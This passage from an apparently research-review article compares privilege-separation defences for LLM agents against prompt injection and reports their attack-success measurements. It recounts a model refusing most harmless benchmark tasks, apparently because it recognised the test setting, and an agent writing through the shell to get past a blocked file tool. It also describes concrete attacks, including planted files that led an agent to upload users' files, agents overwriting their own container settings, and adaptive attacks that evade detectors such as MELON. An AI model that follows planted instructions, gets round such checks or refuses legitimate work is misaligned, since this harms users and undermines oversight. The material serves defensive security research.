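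An approval applies to the exact bytes that will run, and it works only once. Jing added both rules after tests revealed two flaws. Before that, an agent could get approval for a file of commands and then change the file before the executor ran it. In two of seven tests, the commands deleted a decoy file. An agent could also sometimes reuse an old approval. After the fixes, none of the seven altered files ran, and the executor blocked every attempt at reuse.

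The main test used 117 disguised versions of forbidden commands, such as commands that reach a protected file through an unusual form of its path.

| Version | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Direct execution | 98.3% |
| A gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% |
| The full four-role design | 30.8% |
| The full design with a check of the file's bytes just before execution | 30.8% |
| The same design inside an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% |

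The check of the file's bytes made no difference to these attacks because it targets attacks on the approval process. In a separate set of 31 attacks of that kind, it raised the share blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%. The sandbox accounts for the last drop in the table, from 30.8% to 7.7%. It restricts which files the agent's commands can change, so it can block a disguised command that the gate has misread. Jing didn't test the sandbox without the gate, so the table doesn't show how much the gate adds to a sandbox.

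Jing calculated the 7.7% from a model of the sandbox's behaviour. Running 94 of the commands on the real sandbox gave 66 usable results, and five of those 66 commands (7.6%) had an effect. The two rates agree mostly by luck, because the model had predicted 3.0% for the same 66 commands, and none of the commands predicted to succeed were among the five that did. One of the five deleted a file outside the agent's folder, because the sandbox didn't block deletions on a different drive. The evidence that the sandbox matters is stronger than the evidence for the exact rate. When Jing ran 88 of the commands both with and without the sandbox, 45 that it had blocked went through without it, and none that had gone through with it failed without it.

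The deployed version also refused 6 of 54 legitimate tasks, or 11.1%. (The original count was 11, but five of those refusals were errors in the model of the sandbox.) The gate had approved all six, but the sandbox blocked them, mainly because its list of writable folders was shorter than the gate's. A designer who combines layers therefore has to make their boundaries agree, or approved tasks will fail. The system also let through 23.0% of openly dangerous operations, although this figure, like the others, counts every operation referred to a person as approved.

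For comparison, Jing told three current models to require approval before anything dangerous and gave them 59 of the disguised commands. Claude Opus 5 let 89.8% through, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 94.9% and GPT-6 Astra 100%. This count is harsh because it includes commands for which the model asked for confirmation, but it suggests that a written instruction can't replace a gate.

Jing found that when two processes wrote to the audit log at once, 9.7% of the records were lost, and with eight processes the loss rose to 31.3%. Adding a lock that made the processes take turns reduced the loss to zero. Without such a lock, the record of what isolated agents did would be least complete when many of them were active. All these results come from one researcher's tests on one Windows computer.

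### Building both kinds of split from the same parts

Amazon's L3M provides general-purpose components for building vertical or horizontal privilege separation. Like Jing, *L3M* assumes that an attacker may control a model's next actions and limits what those actions can do.

The parts are grants, mail and sealed programs. A grant lists what an agent may do, such as which folders it can change and which internet hosts it can contact. Software converts each entry into a token that the agent cannot forge, and every operation on files or the network requires the matching token. When one agent starts another, the new agent's grant cannot exceed its parent's:

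grant(child) ≤ grant(parent).

L3M's designers built the system in Lean, a programming language that can also verify proofs, and used Lean to prove this property of the check. Agents communicate by mail, and each grant lists whom its agent may write to. By default, two agents with the same parent can't write to each other. An agent can also write itself a new tool, called a sealed program. The program has to declare the kinds of access it uses, and the software accepts it only if the agent's grant already covers them.

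The quarantined reader is a vertical split made from these parts. For each bug report, an agent that sorts the reports calls a sealed program. The program fetches the page, starts the reader as a new agent with an empty grant, and converts the reader's reply to "yes", "no" or "unclear". Any other reply, or none, counts as "unclear". The sorting agent receives only that one word. The reader then terminates, so an instruction planted in the page cannot affect how later reports are read.

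Nothing forces an agent to use this arrangement. *L3M* acknowledges that an agent that also fetches the page itself will read the planted instruction. This may be hard to prevent, because a sealed program can use only the access its agent already has, so if the program can fetch the page, the agent presumably can too. CaMeL doesn't have this weakness, because its planner can't read tool results.

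The horizontal example protects private source code. One agent can read the code but has no network access. The other, a researcher, can search a few indexes of scientific papers but has no access to the code. The first agent mails the researcher a question about recent training methods, and the researcher searches and mails back a summary.

The question is the only thing that can carry private information out. Let *S* be the source code, *M* all the mail that the private agent sends, *E* everything the researcher sends to the internet, and *Z* the public information available to it. If *M* always has a fixed length of *k* bytes, then

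*I*(*S*; *E* | *Z*) ≤ *I*(*S*; *M* | *Z*) ≤ *H*(*M* | *Z*) ≤ 8*k* bits.

Here *I* is the information that one quantity gives about another, and *H* is the most information a message can contain. The researcher's only information about the code comes from the mail, so its searches can't reveal more about the code than the mail does, however many it makes. *k* bytes can't hold more than 8*k* bits.

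If the mail consists of one 64-byte question, the limit is 512 bits. That is tiny compared with a codebase but enough for two 256-bit encryption keys, so the bound limits the amount of information leaked, not its value. The bound also holds only if the two agents can't signal to each other in other ways, such as through shared files or the timing of their mail. L3M doesn't yet enforce a limit on how much information an agent may send, though its designers describe how it could.

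The researcher's reply is a separate risk because it is free text from an agent that has been reading web pages, so it may carry an instruction planted for the private agent. The private agent has no network access, so it could send the code to the attacker only in small pieces through further questions, but it could still damage the code. A developer could prevent this by limiting the reply to a few fixed words, as with the quarantined reader, but then the private agent wouldn't get the summary it asked for.

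*L3M* measures how much work an agent can do with restricted tools, but it does not test either arrangement against attacks. In its experiments, Claude Opus 5 made three attempts at each of 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents. The score is the share of tasks solved in at least one attempt.

| System | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Claude Code with all permission checks off | 59.5% |
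| L3M with a command line and no review | 41.7% |
| L3M with only tools that are reversible or limited by a token | 27.0% |

Removing the command line from L3M reduced the number of solved tasks by about a third and the number of successful attempts from 34 to 18. Part of the gap between L3M and Claude Code exists because L3M's designers had not yet tuned its prompts or tools.

In another experiment, a second model with no tools reviewed each command before it ran. The two models still disagreed after a short exchange on 2.4% of the reviewed commands, which the system would have referred to a person. That would interrupt the user far less often than a dialog for every command. The review increased the number of model calls by about 85% and left the success rate roughly unchanged. The tasks contained no attacks, so the experiment doesn't show whether the reviewer would catch one.

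## What deployed agents do

Most deployed agents still run as one model with one context, with defences outside the model. Some products now separate privileges inside the agent, but usually only partly or only when someone turns the feature on.

For their survey, Kim and colleagues reviewed six open-source agents, three that write code and three that operate websites. They credited only OpenHands and Nanobrowser with privilege separation.

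| Agent | Version | Privilege separation | Other restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 0.53.0 | None | Runs commands in a sandbox with no network access, and asks the user before leaving it |
| Gemini CLI | 0.13.0 | None | Asks before running any command that isn't on a list |
| OpenHands | 0.59.0 | Horizontal | Has the model rate the risk of each tool call, and asks the user about risky ones |
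| Browser Use | 0.9.0 | None | Strips advertising from pages and replaces secrets with placeholders |
| Nanobrowser | 0.1.12 | Vertical | Marks page text off from the user's instructions |
| Skyvern | 0.2.20 | None | Replaces one-time passwords with placeholders |

OpenHands gives its agents different tools. For example, its coding agent can use the file system and its browsing agent can use the network. An attacker who takes over the browsing agent through a web page can't use it to read the user's files, but might still use it to send the coding agent a misleading report, as in the attacks by Triedman and colleagues. Nanobrowser's planner and navigator have different permissions, so an attacker who controls the navigator can't directly change the plan.

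Unlike FIDES and CaMeL, none of the six agents tracked where untrusted data went. In their review, Kim and colleagues listed each agent's defences but did not test them by attacking the agents. The versions they reviewed are now old. By October 2026, Codex had reached version 0.160.0 and Gemini CLI 0.62.0.

### A container around the whole agent

Many products rely on a container or virtual machine that limits which files and network addresses the agent can reach. This protects the rest of the computer, but it doesn't separate the parts of the agent from one another. If an assistant runs in a container with access to a user's email and drive, instructions in a stranger's email can still make it send out the user's tax return.

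*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, published in May 2026, allows a fairly direct comparison of four similar agents: OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. NemoClaw is OpenClaw running inside a container with a network filter. Users can extend such agents with skills, which are packages of instructions and sometimes programs from outside developers. The researchers tried 16 attacks, which came either from a malicious skill or from someone allowed to message the agent.

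| Aim of the attack | Attacks | Succeeded against OpenClaw | Succeeded against NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the host's secrets or the agent's own code, settings and prompt | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Cross between users, between skills, or into the agent's memory | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Run injected commands or downloaded code | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Message strangers or open any web address | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Change the logs or evade the security audit | 2 | 2 | 2 |

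The container stopped credential theft and changes to the agent's code, but none of the attacks that crossed boundaries inside the agent. One of these attacks let a skill read another skill's private log, and another let one user read a different user's data. The comparison is a little rough because the two agents ran on different messaging services and an attack counted as successful if it worked once in three attempts.

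IronClaw also restricts individual tools. It runs every tool, except those that come through an external server, in a small sandbox that can open only the agent's workspace and approved web addresses. Seven of the 16 attacks succeeded against IronClaw, and four did not apply. IronClaw separates what its tools can reach, but the model still reads all their results in one context.

The researchers propose adding that missing separation. Each tool call would get its own context with only the data it needs, and each skill could run in a fresh context with a few narrow permissions. Software outside the model would enforce the permissions, so a weather skill could not open the user's email. Text would also carry a label showing its source. This would be a horizontal split by function, with some of the label tracking used in FIDES. IsolateGPT's difficulty with free text between its spokes would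 presumably arise here too.

A container also can't detect when an agent uses a permitted connection for a forbidden purpose. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an attack on Claude Cowork, an office assistant that runs code in a virtual machine. Cowork's network filter allowed traffic to Anthropic's servers, which the product needs. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload the user's other files to that account. The filter allowed the upload because it checked only the destination.

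Anthropic fixed this by making the filter reject any request that doesn't carry the session's own key. A vertical split, in which a processor with no network tools reads the file, could have stopped the attack earlier.

The container's own settings need protection too. Kim and colleagues describe a flaw in early versions of AutoGPT, another open-source agent. An attacker's instructions on a web page could make the agent overwrite the file that configured its container. When AutoGPT restarted, it launched the attacker's container, which gave the attacker access to the host. Later versions made that file read-only, which prevents this attack from reaching the host but leaves the agent just as easy to manipulate.

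Containers are popular partly because they let agents work with fewer interruptions. Anthropic found that a sandbox for Claude Code, its coding agent, reduced permission prompts by 84%. The sandbox lets the agent read files and write inside its workspace, but blocks network access by default.

### Sub-agents with fewer tools

Coding agents can also hand part of a job to a sub-agent, a new model instance with its own context. In Claude Code, a definition file can list the tools a sub-agent may use, and the program withholds the rest instead of relying on a prompt to forbid them. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the built-in Explore sub-agent searches code and returns a summary, but has no tools for writing or editing files.

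A developer can use these parts for either kind of split. Explore resembles a processor, because it reads a lot of text with few tools and reports to a main agent that has more tools. For a horizontal split, the developer can connect an outside service, such as a browser, to only one sub-agent. The main agent then lacks the service's tools, and their descriptions stay out of its context. But Anthropic presents sub-agents mainly as a way to keep long search results out of the main conversation, and several details make them weaker as a security boundary.

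If a sub-agent's definition doesn't list any tools, the sub-agent inherits nearly all of the main agent's tools. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that sub-agents inherit permissions too. It tested Claude Code 2.1.289, Codex CLI 0.160.0 and Gemini CLI 0.62.0 in three permission modes each, and in all 45 runs a sub-agent could write outside the workspace exactly when its parent could. In Claude Code, a sub-agent can't choose a stricter mode if the main agent is running with permission checks off.

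A tool list can be less restrictive than it looks. Anthropic's documentation describes a "safe researcher" that may read files and run shell commands but has no tools for writing or editing. Anthropic says it can't write files, but a shell command can write one unless the permission settings or a sandbox prevents it. Li and colleagues observed this gap in Gemini CLI. Its file tool blocked writes outside the workspace, but the model wrote the file through the shell in all five runs, four times after the file tool had blocked it.

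Anthropic's documentation offers a partial remedy, a script that checks each command before it runs. The example script, written for a sub-agent that may only read a database, blocks commands containing words such as "insert" or "delete". Jing's tests with disguised commands suggest that such checks are easy to evade.

Giving a sub-agent persistent memory automatically turns on its tools for writing and editing files. A developer who adds memory to a read-only code reviewer may therefore unintentionally undo part of the restriction.

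An attacker might change the definition files themselves. Claude Code detects edits to these files within seconds and applies them the next time it starts that sub-agent. With permission checks off, the agent can write to the folder that holds the files without asking. A hijacked main agent could presumably use this to give a sub-agent more tools. Li and colleagues showed that all three coding agents could edit their own settings files in this mode, but did not test whether the programs then adopted the changes.

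A sub-agent's report can also carry the attacker's text back to the main agent. Anthropic notes that a sub-agent can read untrusted text and return only structured facts, but that the attacker gains a new route if the main agent trusts the report more than an ordinary tool result. Li and colleagues tested a simple version of this attack, in which a sub-agent's report included a label with a false sender's name. Claude Code rewrote the label, and Gemini CLI enclosed the whole report in a fixed format. Codex CLI passed the label on in a form that the main model could not distinguish from a real one. Li and colleagues did not measure whether the label changed the main model's behaviour.

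Claude Code makes a small vertical split by default when it opens a web page. Anthropic's *How we approach security* says the web tool uses a separate context window to keep malicious prompts out of the main one. The main agent can still download a page with a shell command, which puts the output in the main context. In the most cautious mode, the user has to approve such commands unless she has already allowed them.

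OpenClaw leaves more of the work to its users. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* recommends a "reader agent" with no tools, or only read-only ones, that summarises untrusted text for the main agent. This is a vertical split, and OpenClaw's software can enforce the tool restrictions. But the summary is free text, so it may repeat a planted instruction. A user who sets up a reader agent also has to change the default setting that lets every OpenClaw agent message every other one.

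The documentation also warns about a feature that handles incoming Gmail messages. Each message gets its own conversation context, but the agent that reads it keeps all its tools and its access to the workspace. An instruction in one email therefore stays out of the context for the next, but the agent could still use any of those tools and that access to follow it.

### Chrome's checking model and site limits

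Browser agents read pages from many sites while the user may be logged in to her bank or mailbox. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes Google's design for its browser. Gemini is the planner, and it reads web pages directly. Before Chrome carries out an action, a second model, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether the action serves the user's goal. If it doesn't, the critic rejects the action and the planner must try again.

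The critic receives only metadata about the proposed action, never the unfiltered page. This vertical split protects the component that approves actions rather than the one that plans them. Parker names the Dual LLM pattern and CaMeL as partial inspirations. Chrome omits CaMeL's protection of the plan so that the planner can respond to the page's content. Its design is therefore closer to Jing's separation of proposing from approving.

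Software controls what the critic receives, but the decision is still a model's judgement. An attacker who controls the planner also has some indirect influence over the action the critic judges. An action can fit the user's goal and still be harmful. If the user wants a T-shirt, adding one to the basket looks right even when a planted review has persuaded the planner to pick a fraudulent seller.

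Some coding agents also have a checking model, but shield it less. Li and colleagues found that Codex CLI's checker receives tool output and the agent's own justification along with the proposed action, so a planted instruction can reach the checker. When they simulated crashes and malformed replies, the checkers in Codex CLI and Claude Code blocked the action every time. They did not try to trick either checker into approving a harmful action.

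Chrome's other main barrier limits which sites the agent may use. For each task, a gating function that isn't exposed to web content sorts the relevant sites into two sets. The agent may read sites in both sets but may click and type only on those in the second. The browser enforces this by withholding content from all other sites, so the planner never receives an advertisement that comes from one of them, for instance.

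Approving sites for each task limits what the agent can reach, but it isn't a horizontal split, because one planner still reads all the approved sites in the same context. If the user asks the agent to copy ingredients from a recipe site into a supermarket basket, an instruction planted in the recipe can still affect the order. The agent should not be able to reach the user's webmail, though, because the task doesn't need it.

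Chrome also has some checks that don't depend on a model's judgement. The planner can open an address it wrote itself only if the address is already known and public, which makes it harder to hide private data in a link. The browser asks the user before the agent visits any site on a list of sensitive sites, such as banks.

Google's initial version of the site limits tracked the sites where the agent could act, but not the larger set it could read. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, show how an attacker can exploit an agent's ability to read other sites. In their attack, the user visits a malicious page that embeds another site, such as her bank. Browsers normally stop the outer page from reading the embedded one. But when she asks the agent for a summary, it follows a planted instruction to include the bank's content and type the result into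 a form that automatically sends it to the attacker.

The researchers tested seven browsers in January and February 2026. The full attack worked on ChatGPT Atlas in its agent mode. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet gave their agents the access the attack needs, but the researchers did not complete the attack on those three. In all four browsers, the barrier between sites was only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. The attack also requires that the embedded site allow other pages to embed it, and many sensitive sites do not. However, a malicious advertisement could attack the page around it in the same way.

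Brave, Edge and Firefox had stronger security, mainly because their agents could do less. The most restrictive browsers gave the model limited information about a page in a fixed format. In August, Berschadski (2026) described Chrome's critic and site limits again in *Future Mode Part 2*, but did not say whether the browser now restricts what the agent reads as well as where it acts.

### FIDES in Microsoft's tools

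Microsoft's use of FIDES is the closest that any of these companies comes to shipping a research design. In May 2026 Microsoft added it to Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature that developers have to turn on. FIDES makes a vertical split, and ordinary code checks the labels before each tool call.

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sorts public bug reports. One report contains an instruction to read a file of passwords and post its contents as a comment. By default, the software follows the Dual LLM pattern, so the planner never reads the instruction.

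A developer can instead let the planner read the report and rely on the labels alone. The planner may then follow the instruction and open the password file. But the file's contents are labelled private, and the tool for posting comments accepts only public data, so the software blocks the comment. The developer can also set the software to ask the user instead.

The labels can prevent leaks that involve no attacker. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of Alex, who asks an agent to answer his email. Priya has sent him confidential sales figures, and Marco has asked about them. Once the agent has read both messages, the people who may read its reply are

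{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex},

so the agent can't send the reply to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco in on her message, it could.

Microsoft also worked with GitHub on an experimental version for Copilot CLI, a coding agent. The user has to switch it on, and it enforces policies for only some of the tools that connect to GitHub. GitHub's server applies broad labels, marking files and issues from public repositories as untrusted and those from private repositories as trusted. Outside text that someone copied into a private repository would presumably count as trusted, as with forwarded emails in f-secure.

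In Agent Framework, the agent's developer has to label each data source. The software treats data from an unlabelled source as trusted and public, so a missing label removes the protection without warning. Microsoft has asked developers whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted instead. That would be safer but would block more legitimate work until someone had labelled every tool.

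## What each policy stops and what it costs

One way to compare vertical and horizontal separation is to work out the reach of an injection, which is how much of an assistant an attacker could control through a single piece of planted text.

### The reach of an injection

The reach of an injection is the set of privileges held by every component that reads the injected text, plus any privileges those components can get others to use by sending them messages. Let *P*(*c*) be the privileges of component *c*, and write *c* → *d* if *d* acts on what *c* tells it. Let *C*(*x*) contain every component that reads the text *x*, and every component that a chain of arrows connects to one of those. Then

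reach(*x*) = the union of *P*(*c*) over all *c* in *C*(*x*).

If *d* will do only certain things at *c*'s request, only those count. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent security, states that how far a compromise spreads among agents depends on how messages travel between them and what memory they share. The arrows represent both message paths and shared memory.

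Suppose an assistant has six tools in three applications. It can read and send email, open and share files on a drive, and read and create calendar events. The user asks for a summary of the morning's messages, one of which contains an injection. In the design that uses both kinds of split, each application has its own planner and processor. The table counts the tools the attacker can reach. These counts are derived from the definition, not measured.

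| Separation | No component acts on another's text | Planners act on their processors' text | The mediator also passes on every request |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Vertical | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Horizontal | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Both | 0 | 2 | 6 |

A vertical split gives the best protection when its barrier holds, but if the barrier fails, the agent is no safer than an undefended one. A horizontal split always leaves the email tools exposed to the attacker, but mistakes by the planner can't increase that exposure. With both splits, the attacker can reach everything only if two barriers fail.

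If the attacker writes the calendar application's description instead of an email, a vertical split is no better than no split, because the single planner reads all the descriptions and the attacker can reach all six tools through it. A horizontal split limits the attacker to two tools, provided that only the calendar agent reads the description. IsolateGPT doesn't quite meet that condition, because its hub reads descriptions too.

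The number of tools is a crude measure of harm. An attacker with the email agent's two tools could forward the whole mailbox, while one who could only open files and read the calendar would have no direct way to get the contents out. The count also leaves out the data in a processor's prompt and the false summaries the processor can write.

An experiment with OpenClaw shows why the definition should include messages. In *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, Cheng and Tsao (2026) collected 649 emails that had successfully attacked a single agent built on GPT-5 mini. They then split the agent into a reader, which sees the email but can only store a summary, and an actor, which can send email but sees only the summary.

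| Version | Attacks that succeeded, out of 649 |
|---|---|
| One agent | 649 |
| One agent that puts its summary into fixed fields | 92 |
| Reader and actor, free-text summary | 2 |
| Reader and actor, summary in fixed fields | 0 |

Cheng and Tsao call the split a hard constraint that holds whatever the models do, which is true of the reader because it has no tool for sending email. The actor can send email, and in the version with no successful attacks, 63.7% of the summaries it received still carried some injected content. That result therefore depended on the actor ignoring the injected content. The improvement is also somewhat overstated, because the 649 emails were selected from attacks that had worked once, and some would probably have failed on a second try against the same agent.

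### Seven threats

The survey by Kim and colleagues lists six routes of attack on agents. Four of them matter for the choice between splits: planted instructions, false data, poisoned tools and attacks on memory. The other two are a user who attacks the agent directly and a model with a hidden backdoor. Neither kind of split helps much against these, because a vertical design trusts the user's request and the planner's model. The table below also includes two problems that can occur without an injection.

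| Threat | Vertical | Horizontal | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected email | Can't choose tools if the planner receives only opaque or restricted answers | Can misuse every email tool, but needs the mediator to reach other applications | Can't choose tools, even within email |
| Malicious application's output | Same as an injected email | Stays in one compartment unless another model reads it | Can't change the plan, but can give a false answer |
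| Malicious tool description | Can steer any planner that reads it | Affects one agent, if the mediator's planner doesn't read it | In ACE, can at most win its application a place in the plan |
| Corrupted values in a correct plan | Get through unless code checks them | Get through to any application the mediator connects | Get through unless code checks them |
| Theft of stored data | Limited to what the task needs, if a minimiser runs first | Limited to one application's data | Limited to what the task needs from one application |
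| Denial of service | A bad answer can make the plan fail | One failed application need not stop the rest | Any task that needs the hostile application can fail |
| Error with no attacker | Prevents unplanned actions, but plans break when results are unexpected | Stops applications from interfering with each other | Has both of these effects |

No privilege split by itself stops corrupted values, such as a false address for Bob in the meeting notes. Stopping them requires either a check on the value itself, as in CaMeL, or a list of approved recipients.

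*ACE*, which proposes the ACE design, includes a table showing which attackers each design is meant to resist. The weaker of the table's two attackers controls an application's code and output, and the stronger also controls the application's description and its declared inputs and outputs.

| What the attacker wants | IsolateGPT | f-secure | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| To change the plan | Weaker only | Weaker only | Both |
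| To change what happens as the plan runs | Neither | Weaker only | Both |
| To stop the task | Neither | Weaker only | Both |
| To steal private data | Depends on the user | Neither | Both |

ACE ranks highest partly because of how its designers scored the cells. They score a system "neither" after a single demonstrated attack, so IsolateGPT gets no credit for keeping the email agent away from the drive. The privacy comparison is also uneven, because ACE's protection, too, depends on the user, who sets the labels. f-secure's low privacy mark is fair, because its proof covers only the plan. The table is most useful for showing the difference between the two attackers, since f-secure loses all its protection once descriptions are hostile.

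### Both splits on the same tasks

Peters-Gill and colleagues ran the closest thing to a direct test. They adapted AgentDojo by dividing each setting's tools among two to four agents under an orchestrator. The office tools, for example, went to an email agent, a calendar agent and a drive agent. This is a horizontal split without a mediator, because the orchestrator passes free text between the agents. They then added CaMeL's vertical split inside each agent.

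Dividing the tools barely changed how many harmless tasks were completed. Averaged over five models, a single agent completed 71.0% of them and the divided system completed 71.7%. Attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases with only the horizontal split, and in 0.2% when CaMeL was added inside each agent. Two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, account for nearly all of the 12.9%. Peters-Gill and colleagues report no attack results for the undivided agent, so the test shows how much protection a vertical split adds to a horizontal one, but not how much the horizontal split provides by itself.

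The remaining 0.2% exposes a weakness in combining the two. In a demonstration with GPT-5.2, the user asks for a summary of all job applicants to go to Julie on Slack, a workplace chat service. In simplified form, the orchestrator's program is:

```python
info = database_agent("Retrieve the applicants' details")
summary = processor("Summarise this", info)
notification_agent("Send this to Julie on Slack: " + summary)
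```

The database contains a planted instruction to email the data to an outsider. The orchestrator's planner never reads it, but the last line pastes the summary into the notification agent's instructions, and that agent's planner treats all its instructions as coming from a trusted user. It writes a plan that sends both the Slack message and the email, so the data leaks even though every agent follows CaMeL's rules.

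Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that any such hierarchy with at least two agents and one untrusted tool has this problem, assuming the agents are flexible enough to carry out ordinary two-step requests. At least one request will lead one agent to put the tool's output into another's instructions, but the proof does not show that such requests are common.

Their remedy gives each agent two inputs, a message that its planner reads and a set of opaque variables that it doesn't:

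```python
notification_agent("Send the summary to Julie on Slack",
                   variables={"summary": summary})
```

The interpreter blocks any call whose message depends on a tool's output. With this rule, none of the attacks succeeded. On the industrial equipment tasks, the rule lowered the success rate by a further 3.2 percentage points on average, and by 0.85 points for the two strongest models. These drops are small compared with the 21.6 points already lost by using CaMeL inside each agent.

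### Compromise and consequence

An attack success rate combines two events. The model has to choose a harmful action, and the software has to carry it out. Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, measures them separately. Let *q* be the model's request, *I*ₜ the set of requests that task *t* permits, and *p* the access rules in force. Then

*C* = 1 if *q* is not in *I*ₜ, and 0 otherwise

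*H* = 1 if *C* = 1 and the software carries out *q* under *p*, and 0 otherwise.

*C* records a compromise and *H* a harmful consequence. Hagverdiyev let the model read the planted text, recorded its next request, and submitted that same request under four sets of rules, resetting the files and accounts each time. Running the agent again under each set would confuse *C* with *H*, because the model might ask to delete a file on one run and only read it on the next. One set gave the agent a broad access token, and the other three limited it to the actions and resources the task needed.

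The test used 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments, and five small models run on a local computer. Of 6,393 requests, 2,054 went beyond the task. The software carried out 1,649 of these with the broad token and none with any of the limited ones. The harmful share with the broad token ranged from 8.9% to 37.8% across the models.

The other 405 requests failed even with the broad token, for reasons unrelated to any defence. An ordinary test of the limited tokens could have included these among the requests the tokens blocked.

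Hagverdiyev notes that one should expect zero from correctly enforced limits. Hagverdiyev also wrote the limits by hand for each task, which a personal assistant couldn't rely on. In an earlier trial, an agent paid the same legitimate bill twice, and the limits allowed it because both payments were in scope. Refusing an action also doesn't complete the user's task. After a refusal, Qwen3 4B always continued safely, but Mistral 7B did so only about 54% of the time.

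The study tests access rights rather than separate agents, but its two measures, *C* and *H*, help explain the effects of each split. A strict vertical split lowers *C* for the planner. A horizontal split lowers *H*, but the email agent remains as easy to compromise as before.

### How often current models resist

If models reliably ignored planted instructions, *C* would be near zero and neither split would be worth its drawbacks. Recent results vary greatly for agents with no privilege separation or only a loose division of tools.

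| Model | Attacks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | AgentDojo's, with the tools divided among agents | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | The same | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 22,899 emails from a public contest | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 200 cases from INFUSE, a set of varied injections | 6.5% |
| GPT-5 | 500 cases with real-world tools | Above 90% |
| GPT-5.2 | Instructions planted in bug reports | 97.0% |

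The first two rows come from Peters-Gill and colleagues, the third from Cheng and Tsao, and the last from Hu and colleagues' tests of Twin Agent. The remaining rows come from *INFUSE* (2026) and *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026).

The rate seems to depend more on the attack than on the model. Contestants wrote the 22,899 emails to fool Phi-3 and GPT-4o mini, and a newer model resists most of them. The bug reports hid the harmful step among the instructions a repair agent is supposed to follow. A plan helps much less when nothing forces the agent to keep to it. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* also found that planning before acting lowered the average attack success rate only from 90.6% to 79.1%.

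### Attackers who adapt

A weak defence can look strong when it is tested only against fixed attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. They designed their attacks for each defence. In one method, a model proposes a text to plant, software scores how close it came to working, and the model revises the best attempts. They also trained a model to write attacks, used the target model's gradients, and ran a contest with over 500 people.

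| Kind of defence | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Marking or repeating text to emphasise the user's task | From as low as 1% to above 95% on AgentDojo |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | From 2% to 96% on AgentDojo |
| Filtering | Four detectors of planted instructions | 71% for one, above 90% for the others |
| Secret test | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows how it works |

MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, MELON flags the results as containing an injection. An attack adapted to MELON added a sentence telling any system that was only summarising the text to ignore the injected instructions, so the harmful call appeared only in the first run. In a smaller comparison, the automated search succeeded in 69% of scenarios, and the human contestants together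 succeeded in all of them.

None of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested separates privileges, so their study gives no direct evidence about CaMeL, f-secure or IsolateGPT. f-secure's proof covers every possible untrusted text, so an adaptive attacker would have to exploit something the proof leaves out, such as false values. The results are more worrying for the looser designs, because DRIFT's isolator, the model that screens Twin Agent's hints, and AgentSandbox's response filter all resemble the detectors that Nasr and colleagues broke. The DRIFT and Twin Agent papers do include attacks written against their own systems, but with far less effort than Nasr and colleagues put in.

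A later test supports putting the final check in ordinary code. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups for guarding secrets against an adaptive attacker. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with only their default protections, leaked all three secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in application code that checked each reply before it reached the user let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Code can easily search for a known secret, but it would be much harder for code to recognise a polite email that contains the wrong figures.

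### What the test sets leave out

*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) shows that a perfect score on AgentDojo proves little. The paper's defence is a single model that rewrites each tool result to remove anything that looks like an instruction. With GPT-4o, no attack succeeded and the agent completed 74.1% of harmless tasks, compared with 53.6% in CaMeL's published results. On these numbers the rewriting model is the better defence, but 30% of disguised and adaptive attacks on the Slack tasks got past it. The paper didn't test those attacks on CaMeL. A filter that catches familiar wording can score as well against AgentDojo's standard attacks as a design with a security guarantee.

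They also found faults in how AgentDojo measures utility. Some planted texts overwrite information the task needs, such as the amount on a bill, so the agent fails even if it ignores the attack. One task counts as complete only if the recipient's inbox has gained exactly one message. After they fixed such cases, the utility of an undefended GPT-4o under attack rose from 60.9% to 72.2%. Hagverdiyev also found an error in how attacks are scored. One banking attack is supposed to reveal the name of a service the user pays for, but the scorer can count any transfer to the attacker as a success.

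Some models may also recognise the test. When Peters-Gill and colleagues ran AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks with no attack present, Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of them. The researchers suspect the model associates the setting with prompt injection. If so, its low attack success rate may partly reflect refusals that wouldn't occur in normal use.

InjecAgent's attacks are weak by current standards. An undefended GPT-4o followed 8.3% of them, and 3.8% of those in a version meant to be stronger. Agent Security Bench, which ACE's designers also used, forces the attacker's tools into the agent's list of options. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let GPT-4o choose its own tools, the attack success rate fell from 73.6% to 9.3%.

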